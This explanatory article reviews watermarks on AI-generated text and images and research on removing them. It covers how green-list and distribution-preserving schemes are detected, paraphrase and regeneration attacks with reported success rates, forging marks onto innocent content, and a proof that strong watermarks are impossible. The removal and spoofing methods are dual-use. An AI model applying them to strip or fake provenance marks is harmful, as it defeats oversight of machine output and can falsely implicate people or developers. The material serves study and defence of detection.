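# What watermark removal attacks and impossibility results imply for open-weight AI models

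## How output watermarks work and what an attacker may know

An output watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the text, images or audio that a generative AI model produces. A program called a detector can test for it. Developers add watermarks so that a platform or a teacher can identify items that a given model produced, and so that people who assemble training data can leave out machine-made text. Ordinary chatbots now use watermarks too. Anthropic, for example, marks the text of its Claude models without hidden characters or any difference that a reader could notice.

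Three papers from 2023 argued that an attacker can remove these watermarks. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) attacks watermarked text by rewriting it, and *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) attacks watermarked images. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, no watermark survives a determined attacker. All three papers mostly consider models that a company runs on its own servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), run the model on their own hardware and change it. What the 2023 results imply for open-weight models depends on where the watermark is placed and what the attacker has access to.

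### The green-list watermark

The standard example for text is the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a piece of code called the sampler draws the next token. The watermark steps in between the logits and the draw:

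1. The code combines a secret key with the preceding token (or the last few tokens) and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest.
3. The code adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The sampler draws a token from the adjusted probabilities. Then the whole thing starts again, with fresh lists.

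Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. This affects the output most when the model has no strong preference among tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and the model gives a great many tokens equal probability, the sampler picks a green token about 88% of the time instead of 50%. If the model instead gives 99% probability to a single red token, the sampler still picks that token about 93% of the time, even when every alternative is green.

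Detection doesn't need the model at all. Anyone with the key can walk through a text, rebuild the green list at each position from the tokens before it, and count the tokens that fall on their list. A person who writes without knowing the key will hit green at rate γ, by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds luck:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green tokens. If tokens were green only by chance, G would have a mean of γT and a standard deviation equal to the denominator, so z measures how many standard deviations G is above that mean.

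With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40/7.07, or about 5.7, a score that roughly one unmarked text in a hundred million would reach. If it counts 111, z is about 1.6, just short of 1.645, the usual cut-off for a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the detector reports no watermark. If the detector uses that cut-off, an attacker therefore only has to bring the count down to about 111, not to 100. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this setting with δ = 2 on a small open model, OPT-1.3B, and found an average of 159.5 green tokens per 200, which gives a z of about 8.4.

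Other schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the key only to control the random sampling. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key assigns each candidate token a random number r between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with probability p, but the chosen tokens tend to have high r, and the detector adds up that excess. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), the text watermarks in production belong to this distribution-preserving family. The green-list scheme is easier to reason about, and much of the attack literature targets it.

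### Why some text can't carry a mark

All of these schemes hide the signal in choices among acceptable alternatives, so they have nowhere to hide it when only one wording is acceptable. A model asked to complete "The quick brown fox" will write the same tokens a human would, and no detector can tell identical strings apart. A developer could force a signal into the text by forbidding red tokens outright, but then the model would get the sentence wrong. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), states that a scheme can guarantee detection only for sufficiently random content.

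In the OPT-1.3B experiment, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts at a cut-off of z = 4. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of texts where the model had the least freedom, the detector caught all the rest. The misses were typically passages the model had memorised from human writing, or templates such as lists of dates and times. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledges the same limit for Claude on very short passages and narrowly factual ones.

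The limit matters later for the impossibility proof because an attacker can move away from the mark using the same freedom that lets a developer plant it.

### False alarms and missed marks

A detector can err by flagging an unmarked item or by missing a marked one. For images, Saberi and colleagues call these errors "spoofing error" and "evasion error". The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of marked items that it flags.

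A stricter cut-off lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. With a weak watermark (δ = 1, γ = 0.5), Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 76.7% of watermarked texts at z = 4 but only 50.4% of the same texts at z = 5. In theory, the stricter cut-off reduces false alarms from about 3 in 100,000 to about 3 in 10 million. Whether that is worth losing a third of the detections depends on the use. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays will accuse about 500 innocent students at a cut-off with a 5% false positive rate, but should expect to accuse none at z = 4.

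The z formula assumes that the green count follows a bell curve and that each token is an independent coin flip, but real text routinely violates the second assumption. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so when a bulleted list repeats one pattern of line breaks and symbols, the detector counts the same chance match each time. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran detectors over 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys and found far more false positives than the formula predicts. One ordinary passage had so many green tokens that the test put the probability of a chance result at 1 in 10^21. They then computed the exact binomial probability instead of using the bell curve, and counted each combination of context and token only once. These changes brought the measured rates into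 line with theory for nearly every setting they tried. A published z-score from a detector without them deserves some suspicion.

The other common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked item above a random unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, marked items tend to score lower than unmarked ones, which can happen when an attack lowers their scores more than it needs to. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but it averages over cut-offs nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose one detector scores half of all marked texts above every unmarked text and can't tell the other half from unmarked ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches about half of the marked texts. Suppose a second detector's scores for marked and unmarked texts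 form bell curves of the same width, with the marked curve centred slightly less than one standard deviation higher. Its AUROC is also 0.75, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches fewer than one in ten marked texts.

### What an output watermark isn't

One technology that gets confused with output watermarks is the ownership mark, which a developer puts into a network to be able to prove later that somebody stole it. The developer checks for it by examining or querying the suspect network, whereas an output watermark has to be detectable from a paragraph or picture alone. Papers on both subjects talk about "watermarking the weights", which adds to the confusion.

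Style detectors look for differences between human and machine writing instead of a planted signal. Those differences shrink as models improve, and OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because of low accuracy. With a watermark, the developer draws a random key and can therefore bound the false positive rate for any fixed text, whoever wrote it. A style detector has no such bound, and its error rate depends on who is writing. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that several of these tools unfairly flag non-native speakers of English. Sadasivan and colleagues tested both kinds of detector in one paper, so a reader has to check which kind a given result concerns.

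### Strong and weak, secret and public

A watermark's value depends on how much tampering it survives. Appending the sentence "an AI wrote this" to every answer would mark the text with very low error rates, but anyone could remove the mark by deleting the sentence. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark **strong** if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A **weak** watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

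The definition of a "strong" watermark depends on output quality, meaning how well the output answers the prompt. The attacker needn't preserve the original meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, replacing it with a different, unmarked essay that would earn the same grade counts as a successful removal. This standard is demanding for the defender, and whether it is the right one is debatable. A student may want any good essay, but someone who needs to pass on a specific text can change less of it. Weak watermarks are still useful because most people will never try to remove them, and a company filtering its training data faces no attacker.

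Watermarking schemes also differ in who can run the detector. With secret-key detection, only the key holder can test a text and everyone else has to ask, while public detection lets anyone test it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, built a public scheme, whose detector contains no secret, by embedding a cryptographic signature in the text. Most providers keep their detectors private for fear of helping attackers. Milis and colleagues measured how much a detector helps an attacker who can swap up to a tenth of the words in a text. With a Gumbel-max watermark, the attack removed the mark from 1.5% of texts without a detector, 1.6% with a detector that answered only yes or no, and 72.2% with one that revealed a score for every token. For the green-list scheme, the same figures were 8.6%, 10.7% and 15.9%. The danger therefore comes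 mostly from the detailed scores, and its size varies a good deal by scheme.

### Where the mark sits

The green-list scheme and Gumbel-max are both sampler watermarks, which means the code that picks each next token adds the mark and the model's weights are unchanged. A weights-based watermark is built into the weights, so the model produces marked output without special sampling code. A developer can create one by, for example, training the model to imitate marked text or adding a secret pattern of small changes to the weights.

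For a company that serves its model over the internet, the choice between watermarking through the sampler and through the weights is mostly one of convenience, since users never touch the sampler. The choice matters far more once the weights are public. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that users of such a model see the next-token probabilities directly and can sample from them without the watermarking step. They also add a requirement that closed models never had to meet, which they call durability. A durable watermark stays in the weights after changes to the model, such as further training (fine-tuning), blending with another model (merging) or storing the weights at lower precision (quantization).

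### Three attackers

The weakest attacker has only the watermarked output. This person can cut passages, swap words, or crop and compress an image, but can't tell which changes will weaken the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much this matters for a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, with γ = 0.5, when the attacker changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn two tokens red, the one replaced and the one after it, because the replacement also changes the green list for the next token. An attacker who knew the lists could therefore turn 400 tokens red, and z would still be 6.3. Without the key, half of those tokens would stay green by chance, so only about 200 would turn red and z would stay near 19.

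A stronger attacker also has another model to do the rewriting. This model can be much worse than the watermarked one, as long as it can rephrase a paragraph or repaint an image. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered this attacker but assumed that public models would be much weaker than the watermarked model, so rewriting would make the text less fluent. They also noted that somebody with an equally good unwatermarked model would have no reason to use the watermarked one. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that the gap between open and closed models has been narrowing, which makes the case of an equally good model more pressing than that of a much weaker one.

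The most powerful attacker has the marked model's weights. This attacker can avoid a sampler watermark by running the model with an ordinary sampler, which produces unmarked text. If the watermark is in the weights, the attacker can alter the model before generating text, and can also do anything to the output that weaker attackers can.

The three 2023 papers mainly concern attackers who don't have the weights. Sadasivan and colleagues pass marked text through a separate paraphrasing model. Saberi and colleagues regenerate images with a denoising model, or train a stand-in for the detector on marked images they have collected. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the marked model but not look inside it, and has weaker open models to work with. But their definition of a watermark lets the developer alter the model's internals in any way, so it covers weights-based watermarks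 as well as sampler-based ones.

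## What paraphrasing and regeneration do to watermarked text and images

When a rewriter replaces a phrase in text that carries a green-list watermark, the new pairs of neighbouring tokens are green only at the chance rate γ, so the signal survives only in the pairs left unchanged. In the OPT-1.3B experiment (200 tokens, γ = 0.5), watermarked texts averaged 59.5 more green tokens than expected by chance. A detector with a 1% false positive rate requires a surplus of about 16.5, so the typical text goes undetected if a rewrite of the same length keeps fewer than about 28% of the pairs.

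### Repeated paraphrasing of news text

Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether freely available software can rewrite text that thoroughly. They took 1,000 news articles, gave the first 300 or so tokens of each to a watermarked model, and had it write about 300 more. They used the next 300 tokens of the real article as the human comparison. The watermarked model was mainly OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They rewrote its output with DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to paraphrase, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a general-purpose chatbot. They then fed each paraphrase back in for another round, up to five times.

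At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of the original watermarked passages. One round of paraphrasing cut that to 80.7% with DIPPER and 54.6% with LLaMA-2. Two rounds brought it below 50% in every setting, and five rounds below 20%. Five rounds with DIPPER took about 36 seconds per passage. Detection fell further when the attacker could also query the detector and pick the paraphrase with the lowest score, dropping to 4.0% for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

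Watermarks that don't use green lists can have the same weakness. In a separate test on Llama-2-13B, the same team attacked a watermark that, like the text watermarks in production, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Detection fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one round and to 26.4% after five.

To measure how much the rewriting damages the text, the team had three people score each paraphrase of 20 passages from 1 to 5. About 70% of the DIPPER ratings were 4 or 5 for preserving the content, and 89% were 4 or 5 for grammar. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 passages, and the 70% is an average over all five rounds. In the fifth round, where detection is lowest, the content figure was 61%, and in another 17.5% of ratings, the rater judged that the paraphrase kept the topic but lost most of the information. LLaMA-2 preserved the content better, with 80% of its fifth-round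 ratings at 4 or 5.

A content score of 4 also allows for errors in minor facts, and some of the errors in the paper's printed examples aren't minor. In one, the paraphraser turns a boy's appendix operation into the removal of "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". In another, the Irish women's under-19 football team has become Northern Ireland's by the third round of paraphrasing, and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece have become wins over Spain and Scotland. But when the researchers paraphrased passages from a reading-comprehension test, a model still answered at least 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 97% before. A spammer can tolerate an occasional invented fact, but somebody passing off a news report or a legal memo has to check the output by hand.

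Both paraphrasers were smaller than the model whose watermark they removed, and anyone could download them. Even a company that watermarks its own model perfectly cannot control the unwatermarked open models that people use to rewrite its output. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the loss of quality to shrink as paraphrasers improved, and open models have improved much since 2023, so the ratings above probably overstate how much quality an attacker would lose today. By contrast, light editing rarely removed a watermark in the 2026 tests by Milis and colleagues, where the attacker swapped up to a tenth of the words without access to a detector.

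### A ceiling on every detector

The same paper proves a limit on how well any detector can do. The limit uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A detector flagging a text is one such event, so at any cut-off, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV.

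AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. That curve can't go above 1, and it can't go above the false positive rate plus TV. Inside the unit square, these limits cut off a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, which leaves

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

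This theorem doesn't prove that watermarks can't work, though people sometimes cite it that way. It limits style detectors more as models get better at imitating people, because the TV distance between model and human text gets smaller. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated this distance for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that it shrank as the model grew. A watermark deliberately increases the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the bound for a watermarked model can therefore be close to 1, which is too high to rule out reliable detection.

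The bound limits watermark detection only after the text has been paraphrased, a case covered by a corollary in the paper's appendix. For a given marked passage, the corollary applies the formula to the total variation distance (TV) between the distribution of versions a paraphraser would produce and the distribution of versions humans would write to express the same meaning. Under a second corollary, the share of paraphrases that the detector flags can exceed the share of human versions that it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of the human versions, it flags at most 11% of the paraphrases.

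The result then depends on how small that total variation distance is, and Sadasivan and colleagues didn't estimate it for DIPPER or any other paraphraser. The distance may be large, because a paraphraser that reuses watermarked phrases from the original writes differently from a person who starts only from the meaning. Experiments would have to measure how much of the original wording survives.

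According to Sadasivan and colleagues, the green-list team objected that a language model draws its "random" choices from a deterministic generator, and that a human would almost never produce one of the exact texts the generator leads to, so the true TV is nearly 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector can exploit this without the generator's seed, and that an evader could randomise the seed. That reply seems weak against a company's watermark, because the company chose the key and its detector uses it, but it is much stronger for an open-weight model, because the user controls the sampling.

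### How much text the detector gets

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound covers a single sample, while a detector often has many. With n independent samples from the same source, the relevant distance is between collections of n samples, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

Suppose some feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences, and the two kinds of sentence don't differ otherwise. Then TV = 0.1, and the formula caps AUROC at 0.595 for one sentence. In 400 independent sentences, the feature will appear in about 200 if a human wrote them and about 240 if a machine did, with a standard deviation of about 10 in each case. The two distributions barely overlap, so counting the sentences with the feature gives an AUROC of about 0.998. With 100 sentences it is about 0.92.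 The number of sentences needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in a document aren't independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment several times. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent samples, in which detection still becomes possible with enough text, but stronger dependence means more text is needed. Their experiments used ordinary detectors, not watermarks. A single paraphrase reduced the detector's performance by roughly 15%, and longer passages still improved detection.

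For watermarks specifically, the evidence comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They argue that a paraphrase dilutes a mark without erasing it, because rewriters reuse names, long words and stock phrases. If each token is still a fraction ε more likely than chance to be green, the expected length needed to reach a given z-score is

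T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

With γ = 0.25 and a cut-off of z = 4, a text in which 30% of tokens are green instead of 25% (ε = 0.2) must be at least 1,200 tokens long to be detected. If only 27.5% are green, it must be at least 4,800 tokens long.

In one study, GPT-3.5 and the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote watermarked text from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The detector's AUROC was above 0.999 without an attack. After paraphrasing, it stayed above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token texts. Fourteen graduate students also tried to remove the watermark while keeping the text's meaning and length, with gift certificates for the most successful. The students weakened the watermark more than either model did, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

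These results don't contradict Sadasivan's, because the two teams measured different things. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report detection after a single round of paraphrasing, while Sadasivan's lowest detection rates came after several. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most machine texts when false positives must be rare. In the example with 100 sentences, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 catches only about a third of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that "watermarks can be broken by sufficiently motivated attackers", and their case for watermarking rests on detecting text from people who aren't trying to remove the watermark.

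Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, that whether an attacker can keep the text short depends on the application. Eight hundred tokens is around 600 words. A term paper is longer than that, and so is the combined output of a social media account that posts every day. A product review or a phishing email is much shorter, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that after repeated paraphrasing the detector did little better than guess on passages of 50 or 100 tokens. A platform could pool many short texts, but only if it already knows that they share a source, which a spammer can hide by using a thousand accounts. Detection that relies on length therefore works mostly against people who have to put one name on a long document.

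### Adding noise to images and removing it

The counterpart for images is to have a model redraw the picture. Saberi and colleagues add random noise to a watermarked image and then clean it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. If two copies of a photo differ only by a faint watermark, adding noise much larger than that difference produces a picture that could have come from either copy, and no later processing can recover which one it was. The diffusion model then fills in plausible fine detail, replacing the fine detail that made up the watermark.

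Their theorem puts a floor under the detector's errors after this treatment:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) )

Here e₀ is the share of marked images that the detector misses, and e₁ is the share of unmarked images that it flags. The quantity ᾱ measures how much of the original image remains under the noise, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). W is the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked images, which is the smallest average distance, in pixel values, that the images in one distribution must be shifted to turn it into the other. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. More noise or a fainter mark makes the argument smaller and the guaranteed error larger.

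With ᾱ = 0.5 and W = 1, the two errors must add up to at least 0.62, so a detector that never flagged an unmarked image would miss at least 62% of the marked ones. But the paper doesn't show that its marks are as faint as W = 1. For RivaGAN, the faintest, the average distance between an image and its marked copy was 4.19. With that upper limit on W, the formula guarantees a total error of only 0.04. Guaranteeing 0.62 again would require far more noise, with ᾱ near 0.05. The theorem explains why the attack works, but the evidence that it works on real watermarks comes from the experiments.

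Saberi and colleagues ran those attacks on 100 photographs and their watermarked versions. For each watermark, the table gives the average pixel distance and the detector's AUROC after the attack at two noise levels. The higher noise level can visibly alter the picture.

| Watermark | Average pixel distance | AUROC, moderate noise | AUROC, heavier noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
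| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The four subtle watermarks all fell below 0.65 at moderate noise, while StegaStamp and Tree-Ring were barely affected. Tree-Ring hides its pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image, so the marked image has a different composition from the unmarked version. The two images are very far apart, but a viewer who sees only the marked one has nothing to compare it with.

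The team built a different attack for these two. They trained an ordinary image classifier to tell 7,500 marked images from 7,500 unmarked ones, then looked for small changes to an image that would fool the classifier. The same changes fooled the real detector, which the attacker never had to query. Changing each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range lowered Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14. The AUROC fell so far below 0.5 partly because the team also altered unmarked images to make them look marked.

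StegaStamp was harder to remove, and its AUROC fell to the level of guessing only when the changes approached 5% of the brightness range, which may leave visible traces. A defender could partly restore Tree-Ring detection by running attacked images through the noising and denoising step before testing them. This raised its AUROC from 0.04 to 0.89 after one of the milder attacks, but only to 0.07 after the strongest. Nothing comparable worked against the noising attack itself, because that attack had already destroyed the watermark information.

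Saberi and colleagues concluded that designing a robust image watermark is hard but "not necessarily impossible". They said the watermark would have to change the image enough and use a pattern that a simple classifier can't learn. Zhang and colleagues, however, proved that a robust watermark is impossible under their assumptions.

Both teams also forged watermarks, which they call spoofing. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled a watermarked model a million times to estimate its green lists for 181 common words. A person could then use those estimates to write text by hand that the detector flagged. Saberi and colleagues blended a watermarked image of pure noise into real photographs, which made the detector flag them. This method could make a developer look responsible for an obscene image.

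### Image watermarks since 2023

StegaStamp's resistance didn't last. It was a target in "Erasing the Invisible", a removal contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks with 300 marked images each. In one, entrants knew the watermarking algorithm but not its parameters, and in the other they knew nothing about it. The organisers scored each entry on image quality and on how many images the detector still flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate. Such a strict cut-off makes the attacker's job easier, but it is still fair to the defender, because a platform that scans a billion unmarked images at that rate will wrongly flag a million of them.

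*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that placed fifth out of 65 in the contest removed the mark from all 150 of its test images with very little loss of quality. Automated metrics produced the quality score, so it doesn't show whether a careful viewer would notice the changes. Still, about a year earlier, Saberi and colleagues could defeat this watermark only with changes that risked being visible. The track where attackers knew the watermarking algorithm is also the closer match for open-weight models, because their developers tend to publish their methods along with the weights.

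Google DeepMind runs the largest watermarking deployment with a published account. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that the company has marked more than ten billion images and video frames across Google's services, and that only trusted testers can use the verification service. The paper also reports state-of-the-art robustness for a variant that Google offers to partners. That claim covers "common image perturbations", such as the cropping and compression a picture undergoes as people repost it, but not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

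*Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting fake faces, cites two less favourable studies. One removed marks from systems similar to SynthID by regenerating the image, with no loss of quality. The other found that even basic alterations degrade SynthID's signal. Saberi's results would lead us to expect the first finding for any faint mark. The second finding is harder to reconcile with DeepMind's own tests, and because *Beyond Generation* summarises it without giving detection rates, it is weak evidence that SynthID fails in everyday use.

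## The proof that strong watermarks are impossible, and its disputed assumptions

The attacks described so far each worked against particular watermarks. Zhang and colleagues designed a single attack meant to defeat every watermark, however well designed, even if the attacker doesn't know how it works. The attacker starts from a watermarked text and makes small random changes, undoing any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the original text, and the watermark is probably gone. The proof that this works rests on four premises. A later team accepted the proof but disputed two of the premises.

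### The four premises

1. The detector has a low false positive rate. For any fixed prompt and output, a freshly drawn secret key leads the detector to flag that output with probability at most ε_pos.
2. The attacker has a quality oracle, a procedure that grades how well an output answers its prompt.
3. The attacker has a perturbation oracle, a procedure that makes a random change to an output. With probability at least ε_pert, the new version is at least as good as the old one.
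4. The random walk mixes. Picture every sufficiently good response as a point, with an arrow wherever one perturbation can turn one response into another. The attacker must be able to get from any point to any other without dropping below the quality bar, and the walk mustn't be locked into a fixed cycle.

Developers can hardly give up the low false positive rate, because a detector that often flags human writing is useless. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could use the watermarked model itself as the quality oracle by asking it to grade its own output, because judging an answer is no harder than producing one. Edelman, Zhang and Barak point out in *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023) that the provider can't stop this by watermarking the grades, since a yes or no is too short to carry a watermark.

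The attack works even if the perturbation oracle is very unreliable. If only one change in a hundred preserves quality, the attack needs a hundred times as many attempts as with a perfect oracle. Some prompts have only one acceptable answer and so allow no changes, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either.

### Why a long walk ends on an unmarked text

If a random walk mixes, then after enough steps the probability of being at each point settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on where the walk began. Together, these probabilities are called the stationary distribution. Similarly, if you shuffle a deck of cards for long enough, you can't infer the starting order from the final one.

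That distribution depends on the prompt, the perturbation oracle and the quality bar, but not on the secret key. The attacker therefore ends up with, in effect, a random good response, and the false positive rate limits how often the detector can flag such a text. If the rate is 10%, the detector misses at least 90% of them.

The theorem itself gives a lower figure. It puts the attacker's chance of success at about (1 − ε_pos)/2, which is 9/20 for a false positive rate of 10%. The factor of 1/2 appears because the theorem assumes mixing only for quality bars at or above the median quality of marked outputs. It therefore covers only walks that start from the better half. Zhang and colleagues also prove a general version, in which mixing holds for quality bars from the v-th percentile upwards:

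success ≈ (1 − v/100)(1 − ε_pos)

This gives 0.45 again with v = 50, about 0.86 with v = 5, and 0.9 with v = 0, which is the highest value any attacker without the key can be sure of. Removing the 1/2 therefore means assuming that the walk also mixes when the bar is low.

The number of attempts is proportional to t/ε_pert, where t is the mixing time, the number of steps the walk needs to get close to its stationary distribution. Up to a constant factor, the paper bounds it by

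t ≤ (1/(1 − g)) · log(1/(π_min · ε_dist))

Here π_min is the stationary probability of the least likely response, ε_dist is how close the walk has to get, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the matrix of step probabilities. A g near 1 means slow mixing. If there are 10^100 equally likely good responses and the attacker wants to get within 1%, the logarithm is only about 235. The bound is then around 23,500 steps if 1 − g is 0.01, but 235 million if 1 − g is one in a million. Nobody can calculate g for real text, because the matrix has a row for every good response. So the theorem guarantees that the attack eventually works, but it can't be used to estimate how long the attack will take.

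An attacker may not need to wait for the walk to mix fully. Full mixing is enough to remove the watermark, but the walk only has to reach some good text that the detector doesn't flag.

### Keeping the quality but not the meaning

The theorem wouldn't hold in general if the attacker had to preserve the meaning of the output as well as its quality. Suppose a prompt asks for a story without naming the characters. The model can hide a watermark in its choice of names, and an attacker who had to keep the names might never be able to remove it. If the prompt specifies the names, the model can't use them to carry a signal and the attacker has no reason to change them.

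In one of the paper's examples, the marked text is a news story about an American football player at a scouting event. After 15 accepted changes, its z-score drops from 7.3 to 2.8, and GPT-4 rates the two versions equally good. But the player came from Iowa by bus in the original and drove in the new version, and his quoted words "I'm not a benchwarmer" have become "I always stand out".

### The attack in practice

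In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue news articles from the first 20 tokens, by default for 200 tokens. A small open model generated replacements for short stretches of the text. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, determined whether each replacement was accepted, usually with a further check by GPT-3.5.

The team attacked three text watermarks: the green-list scheme; Unigram, a variant designed to resist edits; and EXP, a distribution-preserving scheme. They also attacked two image watermarks, including the weights-based Stable Signature, by having another image model repaint small patches. The table gives the average p-value, the probability that an unmarked item would score at least as high on the detector's test.

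| Watermark | p-value before | p-value after | GPT-4 quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-list | 0.002 | 0.187 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.208 | −0.081 |
| EXP | below 0.0002 | 0.312 | −0.068 |
| Stable Signature (images) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.059 | −0.088 |
| Invisible Watermark (images) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.206 | −0.138 |

The average green-list z-score fell from 6.24 to 1.63, just under the 1.645 cut-off for a 5% false positive rate. The Stable Signature result is weaker than it looks because the average p-value was barely above 0.05, so a detector might still flag many individual images at that level. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the repainting model wasn't much weaker than the models under attack.

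GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared each attacked version with the original. A strong preference for the attacked version counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0. An average score of −0.088 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the attacked version by about 9 per 100 comparisons.

These scores probably make the attack look better than it was. A slight preference for the original counted as no loss, and the team averaged the text scores only over examples where the attack succeeded. They also discarded poor watermarked texts beforehand, such as very repetitive ones. They could stop a run once the detector's score fell below the cut-off, which an attacker facing a secret detector couldn't do.

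One control experiment does support the theory. When the team had the small model write the continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked Llama text in all 40 cases. The quality of the attacked texts therefore came from the starting text and the quality checks, so an attacker can use a model that writes far worse than the one under attack.

### Slow mixing and unreliable judges

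*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the quality oracle and the mixing premise on newer models. The researchers wrote 30 prompts for essays, news articles and stories, ranging from a bare "Write a 500-word story" to a detailed plot. Llama-3.1-70B answered each prompt three times under each of three watermarks, producing 270 watermarked texts. The researchers then perturbed these texts in seven ways, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document, for between 100 and 1,000 steps.

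Since they couldn't calculate g, they tested a consequence of mixing. If a walk has mixed, nobody should be able to tell which of two texts it started from. They took two responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model at intervals which response the current version came from. Llama-3.1-70B failed only 53 of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o solved all but four of those 53, and the reasoning model o3-mini solved the rest. In a harder version with 500 sentence rewrites and very detailed prompts, the origin was identified in all 54 tests.

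These walks clearly hadn't mixed, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But a text can keep traces of its origin and still lose its watermark. One essay on space exploration had been transformed by 108 sentence rewrites, but its origin was still obvious to a human because it discussed NASA's Artemis programme and lunar helium-3 in the same place. Shared topics like these carry no green-list signal. Sentence rewriting never hid a text's origin, but it pushed 57% of texts below the detection threshold for one of the three watermarks and 75% for another.

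The evidence against the quality oracle is more damaging. Harel-Canada and colleagues had people compare 795 perturbed texts with their originals, then tested how well automated judges matched the human verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned for this task, scored 77.4 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The human judges rated about a quarter of the texts it approved as worse than the original. Such mistakes accumulate over the hundreds of steps in an attack. The team used a cheaper reward model for the full attacks, and it scored 69.8.

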